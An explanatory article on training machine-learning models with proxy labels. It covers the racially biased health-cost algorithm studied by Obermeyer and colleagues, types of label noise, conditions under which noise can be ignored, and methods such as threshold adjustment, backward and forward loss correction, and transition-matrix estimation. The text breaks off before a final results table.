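# Training on proxy labels and correcting afterwards

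## Proxy labels, true labels and the gap between them

A supervised machine-learning model learns from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a patient's medical record, with the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. Often the answer developers care about has not been recorded, or would cost too much to record, so they train on a cheaper quantity that tends to move with it, such as arrests instead of crimes, or medical spending instead of illness. Researchers call the cheaper quantity a proxy label and the quantity it replaces the true label. A model can predict the proxy label accurately and still be wrong about the true label. The usual tests can miss this error because they compare the model's outputs with the proxy. There are several methods for correcting for the gap between the two labels, and most need a small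 number of true labels.

### The health-cost algorithm

One of the best-documented cases comes from American health care. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial software to score patients and pick those likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They worked with a large academic hospital and had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers can rarely get for a commercial product.

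The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the tool calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race). Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctor, who decided whether to enrol them. The researchers compared how sick Black and white patients with the same score turned out to be.

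At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

The gap comes from the label, which was total medical spending in the coming year. The tool predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year, so accurate predictions of cost necessarily understated how ill they were relative to white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues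 point instead to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to the relationship between Black patients and the health system, including lower trust and doctors' own biases.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap relies on how sick patients actually turned out to be, which isn't known when a model assigns a score, so 46.5% is more useful as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

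Their experiments with other labels come closer to such a forecast. They trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Share of all costs found in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black share of that group |
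|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models have fairly similar predictive performance, and a developer could defend any of the labels, but the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubles between the first and the last. Doctors' judgement did not make up the difference. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if enrolment had been random within each band of scores, and 29.2% if the places had gone to those with the worst predicted health.

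The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and also found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the model's inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

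Government Technology reported that two New York State regulators promptly wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was the tool in question. They asked the company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost". This was correct but did not address the complaint, which was about illness.

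Later work supports changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) measured how much data a model needs to learn each group's records. In a sample of 1,024 patients, Black and white patients in the high-risk category differed clearly on this measure when total cost defined the category, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when chronic conditions defined it. The result suggests that a small sample can be enough to choose between candidate labels, although similarity between groups is only indirect evidence that the sickest patients get the places.

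A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, though a better one. A condition must be diagnosed before it enters the record, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among people with poor access to care as a common bias in medical labels. If Black patients' illnesses go unrecorded more often, the real gap was larger than the measured one. The repair was unusually cheap because the hospital already held health records for every patient in the training data. Where true labels are expensive, developers can afford only a few and must decide how to use them.

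### Labels, posteriors and error rates

Let x be the input, y the true label and ỹ the proxy label. For a yes-or-no question, each label is 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). A *clean set* is a small sample with true labels, drawn from the population the model will be used on.

For an input x, the *true posterior*, η(x), is the probability that the true label is positive, and the *proxy posterior*, η̃(x), is the probability that the proxy label is positive. A model trained on proxy labels estimates η̃. More proxy data will make that estimate more precise, but won't turn it into an estimate of η.

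Two error rates connect the posteriors. The *false-positive rate*, a, is the chance that the proxy is positive when the truth is negative. The *false-negative rate*, b, is the chance that the proxy is negative when the truth is positive. A positive proxy label can arise in two ways, from a true positive that the proxy catches or from a true negative that it gets wrong, so

η̃(x) = (1 − b) · η(x) + a · (1 − η(x)),

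where a and b are the rates that apply at that x.

An invented example shows how this produces the pattern in the hospital data. Suppose the true label is "seriously ill next year", the proxy is "high spending next year", and two patients each have a 50% chance of serious illness, with a = 0.05 for both. In the first patient's group, 20% of seriously ill people have low spending (b = 0.2), so the proxy posterior is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.425. In the second patient's group, the figure is 40% (b = 0.4), so the proxy posterior is 0.325. With a cut-off of 0.4, the first patient gets a place and the second does not, although both are equally likely to become seriously ill.

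### Three kinds of label noise

Machine-learning researchers call errors in labels noise, and classify it by what the error rates depend on. *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Iterative Example Weighting* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) describes the three kinds that matter here.

Under *class-conditional noise*, the error rates depend only on the true label. For example, a laboratory test has this kind of noise if it misses 10% of infected people and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people, whatever their other characteristics. With more than two classes, the rates form a *transition matrix* T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example with true label i has proxy label j. Hiranandani and colleagues call this noise "independent" because the errors are independent of the input given the true label.

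Under *cluster-dependent noise*, the inputs fall into groups, each with its own transition matrix. Arrest as a proxy for crime is an example if police arrest a larger share of offenders in some districts than in others but treat everyone within a district alike.

Under *instance-dependent noise*, the noise rates can differ from one input to the next, even within a class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) illustrates this with handwritten digits. When visual noise thickens the strokes of a 4 and closes the gap at its top, it looks like a 9 and is likely to get a wrong label, while a crisp 4 remains easy to label.

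This distinction determines how much has to be estimated from a clean set. For a yes-or-no label, class-conditional noise is described by two numbers, a and b, which anyone can estimate by counting in a few hundred examples that have both labels. With ten clusters, there are twenty numbers to estimate and a tenth of the data for each pair. With instance-dependent noise, the rates are functions of x. Counting does not work because most inputs occur only once, so any estimate has to assume something about how the rates change between similar cases.

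Health spending is at least cluster-dependent, with race as the cluster. It is probably also instance-dependent, because distance from a clinic, working hours and trust in doctors vary among patients of the same race. The tool's inputs excluded race, so even a correction by cluster would have needed information the model did not have.

### Why a proxy differs from random mislabelling

A proxy is a different quantity from the target and has its own causes. The word "noise" better describes slips, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button, which have no direction and tend to average out over a large dataset. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use the term "outcome measurement error" for a systematic difference between what decision-makers care about and the label that stands in for it. They distinguish this from problems that arise when past decisions affect which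 labels exist. For instance, courts can observe re-arrest only among defendants whom a judge released, and a correction for measurement error does not address the missing cases.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show how systematic error in a proxy label can mislead a model. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one, and neighbourhood has little to do with offending. The person from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record, but police are more likely to arrest that person again. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore raise this person's score, when a model of offending should lower it. In their simulations,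 adding neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrest, but it made predictions of offending worse whenever the link between neighbourhood and offending was weak. They also prove that if the proxy is the truth plus independent random error, extra inputs will in general improve both predictions.

They found the same effect in the hospital case, using the synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model predicted future cost from all 150 available variables. Another predicted the same label from the 128 variables left after removing past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients with three or more chronic diseases at every programme size, and it enrolled more Black patients. So a developer who has to use the cost label can still recover some of the loss if they know roughly how the proxy goes wrong.

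Routine testing against a proxy label will not show whether a model is predicting the wrong thing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used inaccurate claims, which include honest mistakes, as a proxy for welfare fraud. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with age and disability, among other attributes. The system could have passed an evaluation against the inaccuracy label even though it was predicting the wrong thing. Coston proposes testing whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it should not be tracking, such as race. This check needs no true labels, but passing it rules out only the wrong target the tester thought of, and failing it is inconclusive. It can therefore serve as an early warning but cannot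 replace a clean set of true labels.

### Scoring a classifier

With a clean set, a developer can compare a model's predictions with the truth. The usual summary is a *confusion matrix*, which tabulates how often each true class receives each prediction. (The transition matrix compares true labels with proxy labels, and no model is involved in it.) Here is an invented example for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom need extra care:

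| | Model predicts need | Model predicts no need |
|---|---|---|
| Patient needs care | 40 | 10 |
| Patient does not need care | 190 | 760 |

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. A model that predicted "no need" for everyone would score 95% but identify none of the patients in need. *Recall* avoids this problem because it is calculated separately for each class, as the share of the class's members that the model classifies correctly. In the table, recall is 80% for both patients in need (40/50) and the others (760/950).

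The *G-mean* combines the per-class recalls into one figure, their geometric mean. For m classes, this is the m-th root of the product of the recalls. The model in the table has a G-mean of √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8. The model that always predicts "no need" has recalls of 0 and 1, so its G-mean is 0. Because low recall on any one class pulls the product down, the G-mean suits problems in which the class that matters is rare. However, it cannot be written as a sum of separate scores for each example, so ordinary training methods do not optimise it directly.

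### Five views on what to do

The discussion so far treats the error rates as fixed, but Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, hospitals could learn to bill in ways that raise a patient's score. Similarly, when developers train a model to raise a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward* they want, training may push the model toward cases where the two scores disagree.

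Researchers and practitioners handle proxy labels in five broad ways. Some leave them alone, arguing that a model trained on plentiful proxy labels often ranks cases well enough and that a correction can add its own errors. Others model the errors by estimating a and b, or the whole matrix T, and reversing their effect during training. A developer can also *post-shift* the finished model, changing its decision threshold or class weights to suit the clean set without retraining, as Hiranandani and colleagues did with proxy labels on the Adult census dataset. *Reweighting* makes some training examples count for more in the loss (the quantity that training minimises), using the clean set to guide which ones. Finally, a developer can *fine-tune* the model by continuing to train it on the true labels. The appeal of this depends on how many true labels there are.

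These positions differ on two points. The first is whether the proxy's errors depend on the individual case. If they depend only on the true class, a few well-estimated numbers are enough to correct them. If they vary from person to person, the proxy may rank two patients in the wrong order, which no single threshold can fix. However, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under a broad range of case-dependent noise, the proxy posterior still ranks inputs in the same order as the true one. The second point is whether the errors stay the same once a model is optimised against the proxy. A correction fitted to a clean set beforehand relies on error rates that the optimisation may change.

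## The case for training on the proxy and leaving it alone

A classifier only has to pick the most likely class, and it can often do that with the wrong probabilities. Suppose annotators randomly flip 20% of the "yes" labels and 20% of the "no" labels (a = b = 0.2). An input with a true posterior of 0.8 then has a proxy posterior of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The answer is "yes" in both cases, but the margin (the distance from one half) shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18, which is 60% of its original size.

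Researchers call a problem *immune* to label noise if, for every input, the most likely proxy class is also the most likely true class. The best classifier for the proxy labels is then also the best for the true labels, so a developer with enough proxy data can train as if every label were correct.

### When the best classifier stays the same

The easiest case is a proxy that flips each true label at random with probability a. A classifier disagrees with a proxy label when exactly one of them is wrong, so a classifier with a true error rate of R disagrees with a fraction a + (1 − 2a)R of the labels (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*). With 20% flips, a model with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23% of the labels, and a model with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. Both rates look poor, but they are in the right order, so the proxy labels are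 good enough for choosing between the models. Training on them takes more data, because the number of examples that suffices grows as 1/(1 − 2a)², which means 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. If a proxy label costs a hundredth as much as a true one, even 25 times as many labels would cost only a quarter as much.

The flip rate can also vary from case to case. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that the best classifier stays the same as long as the rate at each input is below one half and does not depend on the true label, so annotators can make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones. The guarantee holds only for a cut-off of one half. With any other cut-off, the developer would have to adjust it by an amount that depends on the flip rate at each input.

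Most proxies err more in one direction than the other. For that case, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the exact condition under which the best classifier for the proxy agrees with the best classifier for the true label. When a is below one half and a + b is below 1, the condition amounts to the proxy posterior passing one half only where the true posterior passes (½ − a)/(1 − a − b). Take the two invented patient groups from the previous section, with a = 0.05 in both. In the group where high spending misses 20% of the seriously ill, the true posterior must reach 0.6 before the proxy answer becomes "yes", and in the group where it misses 40%, the true posterior must reach 0.82. Only patients whose true posterior lies between one half and their group's threshold get the wrong answer.

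The best possible classifier is immune to random flips, but some training methods never reach it. Cannings and colleagues show that nearest-neighbour methods and support vector machines approach the best classifier under random flips. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, usually does not unless the classes are equally common. In a simulation with 30% flips and nine negatives for every positive, its error stayed above 7.0%, the lowest achievable, even with large samples.

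### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise* (subtitled "Ignorance Is Bliss"), turned these observations into a general theory that covers many classes and errors of any form. Their central quantity, *relative signal strength*, measures how much of the true posterior's certainty remains in the proxy posterior at a given input. For each class j, take the gap between the highest class probability and the probability of j under the proxy, and divide it by the same gap under the truth. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios:

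M(x) = min over j of [max η̃(x) − η̃_j(x)] / [max η(x) − η_j(x)],

where 0/0 counts as infinity. For a yes-or-no label this reduces to (η̃(x) − ½)/(η(x) − ½), or zero if that ratio is negative. The opening example has a strength of 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. For three classes, suppose the true class is certainly the second and the proxy posterior is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The strength is then (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. If the proxy's most likely class is not the true one, the strength is zero.

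Zhu and colleagues then define a class of problems, Π(ε, κ), in which the strength exceeds κ on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. They ask how large the *excess risk* must be, meaning how much more often a trained classifier errs than the best possible one. With K classes and n proxy-labelled examples, they prove two bounds:

- Whatever the learning method, some problem in the class gives it an expected excess risk of at least ε(K − 1)/K plus a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n).
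- Plain training, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the proxy labels, has an expected excess risk of at most ε plus a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and the family must contain the best classifier for the proxy.

The second term in each bound shrinks as data accumulates, but the term in ε does not. The proof of the lower bound shows why. It uses a group of inputs, a share ε of the population, whose proxy label is always "class 1" but whose true class could be any of the K. The proxy labels for this group contain no information about the true class, so any method can only guess, and it will be right one time in K however many proxy labels it has.

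Since the two bounds nearly match, no method that has only proxy labels can do much better than plain training across the whole class of problems. Im and Grigas (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion for binary classification in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. This is a strong result about a developer who knows nothing else, but it does not cover one who has a clean set or good reason to think the errors are class-conditional, because that information rules out many of the problems in the class.

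Zhu and colleagues prove that if each input has only one possible true class, immunity holds exactly when the correct label remains the single most common one at every input. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, almost 90% of labels can be wrong without breaking immunity. They checked this with a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.99% with correct labels, 96.60% with 70% of them wrong, 84.86% with 85% wrong and 9.08% with 90% wrong. The requirement is much stricter when the true class is uncertain. Immunity is then guaranteed for every true posterior only if the errors at each input fall evenly on all the wrong classes, and few real proxies have errors like that.

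### Simple classifiers on pre-trained features

The theory concerns the classifier that makes the fewest errors in a family of limited flexibility. A large neural network is flexible enough to memorise wrong labels, and doing so also damages its internal features (the numbers it uses to represent an image). *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) reports that the deep layers of several networks trained on mislabelled images became strongly organised around the wrong classes.

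Zhu and colleagues avoid this by freezing features from a network trained without the noisy labels, then fitting a linear classifier to the noisy labels with no correction. With features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, the classifier reached 99.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) when the labels were correct, and 98.84% when 70% of them were wrong at random.

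They also used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, whose labels contain real mistakes by human annotators. The "aggregate" labels are the majority vote of three annotators, while the "worst" labels use a wrong answer wherever any of the three gave one, so 40.21% of them are wrong. ProMix and DivideMix are specialised methods for noisy labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, aggregate | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
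|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.65% | 96.34% | 73.79% |
| DivideMix | 95.01% | 92.56% | 71.13% |
| Plain linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 98.69% | 95.71% | 83.17% |
| Plain linear classifier, ResNet-50 features from ImageNet | 89.18% | 85.32% | 62.89% |

In the last row, which uses features from an older network, the same noise-ignorant procedure loses to both specialised methods on every set of labels, so DINOv2 accounts for much of its success in the other rows. A fairer test of ignoring the noise holds the features fixed and varies the training. On DINOv2 features, the best of four noise-robust alternatives raised accuracy on the worst labels from 95.71% to 96.66%, and none of the four beat plain training on CIFAR-100N. Freezing the features mattered far more. Training a smaller DINOv2 network itself on the worst labels lowered its accuracy from 91.14% to 67.42%.

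Zhu and colleagues checked how much signal the worst labels had destroyed by fitting one classifier to the clean labels and another to the noisy ones, then comparing their probabilities. They estimate that at most 4% of the inputs have no signal, although 40% of the labels are wrong. This fits the accuracy figures, since training on the worst labels lowers accuracy by only about 3.5 points compared with clean ones.

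Label errors that depend on the image do more harm than random ones. With synthetic image-dependent noise, accuracy was 98.94% at a 20% noise rate, 93.35% at 40% and 74.67% at 50%. With random flips at 50%, it was 99.11%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports keeping noisy labels away from the features, but does not always support doing nothing else. Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, first trained a network on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained it in the ordinary way on noisy labels. The first stage raised accuracy from 73.00% to 82.76% at 40% noise, and from 27.28% to 57.16% at 80% noise. On human labels that were about 40% wrong, accuracy rose from 72.73% to 78.71%. But the pre-trained network reached 88.63% with correct labels, so noisy labels still lowered its accuracy, perhaps because its features could still change during the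 second stage.

Freezing the features doesn't guarantee robustness to label noise either. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, fitted linear classifiers to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with default settings. On features from one network, EfficientNet-B0, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 49.0% when 40% of labels were wrong. A linear classifier with 1,280 features per image can easily memorise errors in a sample that small. Tuning the penalty on large weights brought accuracy back to 85.9%, which supports plain training in a sense, but the tuning used 1,000 clean labels. Zhu and colleagues had tuned theirs on noisy labels. That is sound when labels are flipped at random, because the flips preserve the ranking of models on average, but less so when errors depend on the case. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025)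 reports a smaller loss of accuracy from noise. Handling the noise raised the accuracy of classifiers on a network's intermediate features from 83.2% to 85.2%.

In the hardest test, Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, used frozen DINOv2 features to classify skin lesions into eight categories. With 40% of the labels randomly flipped, a linear classifier fell from 62.2% to 40.9%, and a plain two-layer network from 68.4% to 45.4%. A method that holds the model to its early predictions, made before it starts to memorise errors, reached 55.6%. On a more balanced set of blood-cell images, the plain network fell from 98.5% to 89.4%, while the same method reached 97.3%.

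These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for each class, and the immunity theorems apply only to ordinary accuracy. In the skin data, the most common category has about 54 times as many images as the rarest. If 40% of labels scatter evenly over the other seven categories, the rarest category receives about five mislabelled images from the most common one for every correct label of its own. A developer who cares about rare diseases therefore can't rely on the immunity theorems, even when the flips are random.

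Yet the same experiments show that a correction can do much worse than plain training. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which selects examples that look correctly labelled for the other to train on. When Li and Wang switched 40% of labels to similar-looking diseases, Co-Teaching scored 35.1%, against 53.6% for plain training. It found no cases at all in three categories, one of them a malignant cancer, even though its ordinary accuracy was 68.1%. Islam and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 with case-dependent errors in roughly 10% to 20% of labels. Co-Teaching beat plain training by one to five points, but DivideMix trailed plain training by 10 to 15. DivideMix does far better on the human-labelled benchmark, so the training set-up may explain part of the shortfall.

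### Where more data makes the model surer of the wrong answer

The main objection to leaving a proxy alone concerns inputs where the most likely proxy class and the most likely true class differ. Consider patients with a 70% chance of serious illness in the group where spending misses 40% of the seriously ill. Their probability of high spending is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.435, so the best prediction of the proxy is "no". If a model is trained on 100 such patients, there is about a one in ten chance that more than half of them will have high spending, and the model will then give the right answer by luck. With 10,000 patients this practically never happens.

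Leaving the proxy uncorrected is most likely to fail when its errors run mostly in one direction. If police arrest fewer than half of the offenders in a district, and seldom arrest anyone else, "no arrest" is the more likely label for every resident, including those who are certain to offend. Cheap labels for chest X-rays may have the same problem. To imitate their errors, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) removed true findings four times as often as it added false ones. With 40% of findings missed and 10% of healthy images wrongly flagged, "disease" becomes the more likely label only when a patient's true posterior probability of disease is above 0.8.

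Automatic labelling of poor-quality inputs carries a similar risk. Islam and colleagues had a pool of models label degraded images and found that the errors were concentrated in a few "attractor" classes. The models labelled many kinds of image as frogs when pixel noise was heavy, and as cats when the images were blurred. Careless slips by human annotators are much less likely to change the most common answer, especially after a majority vote. This limits what the CIFAR experiments can support, because their annotators were trying to name the true class, whereas an insurer recording a patient's costs is not trying to record illness.

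Defenders can reply that the lower bound applies to every method that sees only proxy labels. On inputs with no signal, those labels can't reveal a method's errors, and a correction built on a mistaken guess about the errors may spoil inputs that plain training gets right. Defenders can also argue that inputs with no signal may be rare, as in the 4% estimate for CIFAR-10N, and that money spent on better features or a better proxy may do more good than a clever correction. The argument is persuasive for a developer who has no true labels and no idea how the proxy errs. But even if only 4% of inputs have no signal, they could include most of one disadvantaged group, and finding that out takes true labels. Once a developer has paid for even a few hundred true labels, the lower bound no longer applies, and the developer can also use them to estimate the error rates.

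## The case for modelling the label errors and undoing them

A developer who knows the error rates can calculate what the proxy has done to each probability and reverse it. Suppose the noise is class-conditional, so that a and b are the same for every input. The equation linking the two posteriors then rearranges to

η̃(x) = a + (1 − a − b) · η(x).

The proxy posterior is a linear function of the true posterior, going from a to 1 − b as the true posterior goes from 0 to 1. If a + b is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so both posteriors rank inputs in the same order, and inverting the function recovers the true posterior: η(x) = (η̃(x) − a)/(1 − a − b).

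### The corrected threshold

A classifier should answer "yes" when the true posterior is above one half. Putting η = ½ into the equation gives the matching cut-off for the proxy posterior:

a + (1 − a − b)/2 = (1 + a − b)/2.

Take a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, so that the proxy wrongly flags 10% of negatives and misses 40% of positives. The correction lowers the threshold on the proxy posterior from 0.5 to 0.35. A case with a true posterior of 0.6 has a proxy posterior of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, so the usual cut-off wrongly gives "no" and the corrected one gives "yes". Without the correction, as in the chest X-ray example, only cases with a true posterior above 0.8 would get a "yes".

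The corrected threshold still works well when the rates are moderately wrong. If the developer takes b to be 0.3 when it is really 0.4, the threshold becomes 0.40, and only cases with a true posterior between 0.5 and 0.6 are misclassified. But dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies errors in the proxy posterior. An error of 0.02 in η̃ becomes 0.04 in η when the rates sum to 0.5, and 0.2 when they sum to 0.9.

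Correcting with a single pair of error rates cannot change the order of the cases. If a hospital has a fixed number of places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, it will pick the same patients with or without the correction.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived the threshold and showed how to build it into training. Their method weights mistakes on proxy positives by 1 − α and mistakes on proxy negatives by α, where α is the corrected threshold. In the example, the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Proxy negatives get the lower weight because many of them are really positives, while few proxy positives are really negatives. They proved that the weighted error on the proxy labels equals (1 − a − b)/2 times the true error, plus a constant that is the same for every classifier. The classifier with the lowest weighted proxy error therefore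 also has the lowest true error, even among models too simple to represent the posterior exactly.

Their experiments partly support this. The best-known result is an accuracy of 88.5% on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, compared with 90.8% with none flipped. However, the flips were equally common in both directions, so the two weights were equal and the method reduced to an ordinary support vector machine. Six small benchmarks with uneven flip rates (b = 0.3, a = 0.1) are a better test. A corrected logistic loss had the highest accuracy on four of them, and the weighted support vector machine on a fifth. The two methods have similar guarantees but scored 84.4% and 57.0% respectively on the heart-disease data, so the choice of model still mattered a great deal.

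### Correcting the loss or the prediction

The corrected logistic loss is an example of *backward correction*, which changes the penalty for each proxy label so that the errors cancel on average. For a given prediction, let ℓ₊ be the loss if the true label is positive and ℓ₋ the loss if it is negative. The developer looks for two substitute losses, c₊ and c₋, to charge when the proxy label is positive or negative. A true positive has a positive proxy label with probability 1 − b, and a true negative has one with probability a, so the substitutes must satisfy

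(1 − b) · c₊ + b · c₋ = ℓ₊

a · c₊ + (1 − a) · c₋ = ℓ₋.

The solution is

c₊ = [(1 − a) · ℓ₊ − b · ℓ₋]/(1 − a − b)

c₋ = [(1 − b) · ℓ₋ − a · ℓ₊]/(1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, these are c₊ = 1.8ℓ₊ − 0.8ℓ₋ and c₋ = 1.2ℓ₋ − 0.2ℓ₊. The average substitute loss over many proxy labels equals the average true loss, even though the developer has seen no true labels. The same algebra works for rewards from a verifier with known error rates. However, the substitute loss varies more from example to example than the true loss does. In Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, the term for the model's flexibility grows by a factor of (1 + |a − b|)/(1 − a − b), which is 2.6 here and 10 when both rates are 0.45.

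*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to many classes and to deep networks. With the transition matrix T, the posteriors are now related by η̃(x) = Tᵀη(x), where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. Backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse matrix T⁻¹. In the two-class example, T has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9), and its inverse has rows (1.8, −0.8) and (−0.2, 1.2), the same numbers as above.

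*Forward correction* leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. It has four steps:

1. The network outputs a probability for each true class.
2. The training code multiplies these by Tᵀ, which gives the probability of each proxy label.
3. The loss compares this result with the proxy label that the example actually has.
4. After training, the developer removes the multiplication and uses the network's own output.

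Suppose 40% of the examples of a certain kind have positive proxy labels. The loss is lowest when the converted prediction is 0.40, which the network can produce only by giving a true-class probability of 0.6. Patrini and colleagues prove that, for standard losses and an invertible T, the best network under forward correction is the same as the best one trained on true labels. This guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction, which makes the average loss right for every network, not just the best one.

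Forward correction nevertheless worked better in their experiments. They changed 60% of the labels in some or all classes to the label of one similar class, such as from truck to car. At that rate the most common label for an affected class is wrong, so a developer cannot rely on plain training. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
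|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

On CIFAR-100, forward correction with the true matrix came within half a percentage point of training on clean labels (68.8%). There was far less to gain at 20% noise. On CIFAR-10, forward correction raised accuracy from 89.0% to 89.9%, but backward correction lowered it to 84.4%.

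Patrini and colleagues suspect that backward correction suffers from numerical problems or is harder to optimise. The two-class example shows one likely cause. If the network gives a positive-labelled example a probability of 0.9 of being positive, the substitute loss is 1.8 × 0.105 − 0.8 × 2.303 = −1.65. As the probability approaches 1, the loss falls towards minus infinity. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by making more extreme predictions on individual examples.

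### Estimating the transition matrix

The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on the estimate of T. Patrini and colleagues estimated T without any true labels, using inputs whose true class is practically certain. If an input certainly belongs to class i, its proxy posterior is exactly row i of T. In the two-class example, the proxy posterior always lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so the lowest and highest outputs of a well-trained model give estimates of a and 1 − b. To find a near-certain example of class i, they pick the input with the highest predicted probability of *proxy* label i. In practice they usually took the 97th percentile instead of the maximum, which makes the estimate less sensitive to outliers.

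This approach only works if the data includes inputs whose true class is nearly certain. If the highest true posterior in the data is 0.9, the proxy posterior peaks at 0.55, and the developer will estimate b as 0.45 instead of 0.4. The inputs most likely to have a given proxy label must also belong to the matching true class. When 60% of each class takes the next class's label, the inputs most likely to have label i really belong to the class before i, and the method reads off the wrong row of the matrix. This may be why the estimate failed on CIFAR-100, though Patrini and colleagues thought the cause might be the small number of images in each class. By this reasoning, the method reads the wrong row for every class in CIFAR-100, three digits in MNIST and two classes in CIFAR-10. Using the estimated matrix instead of the true one lowered accuracy by 52, 32 and 10 points respectively.

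A clean set avoids this problem. If its examples have both labels, the developer can estimate the error rates by counting. With 300 true positives and b = 0.4, the standard error of the estimate of b is about 0.03, and an error of that size shifts the corrected threshold by less than 0.02. The number of rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of classes. A matrix for 14 classes has 182 free entries, and one for 100 classes has 9,900.

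Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced Gold Loss Correction, which can estimate T from a clean set that has no proxy labels. They train a network on the proxy labels, run it on the trusted examples, and use its average predicted probabilities for examples of class i as row i of T. They then train a new network with forward correction on the proxy-labelled data and the ordinary loss on the trusted data.

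They compared methods by the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average test error as the noise goes from none to its maximum. These are averages over several kinds of noise and trusted shares of 5%, 10% and 25%:

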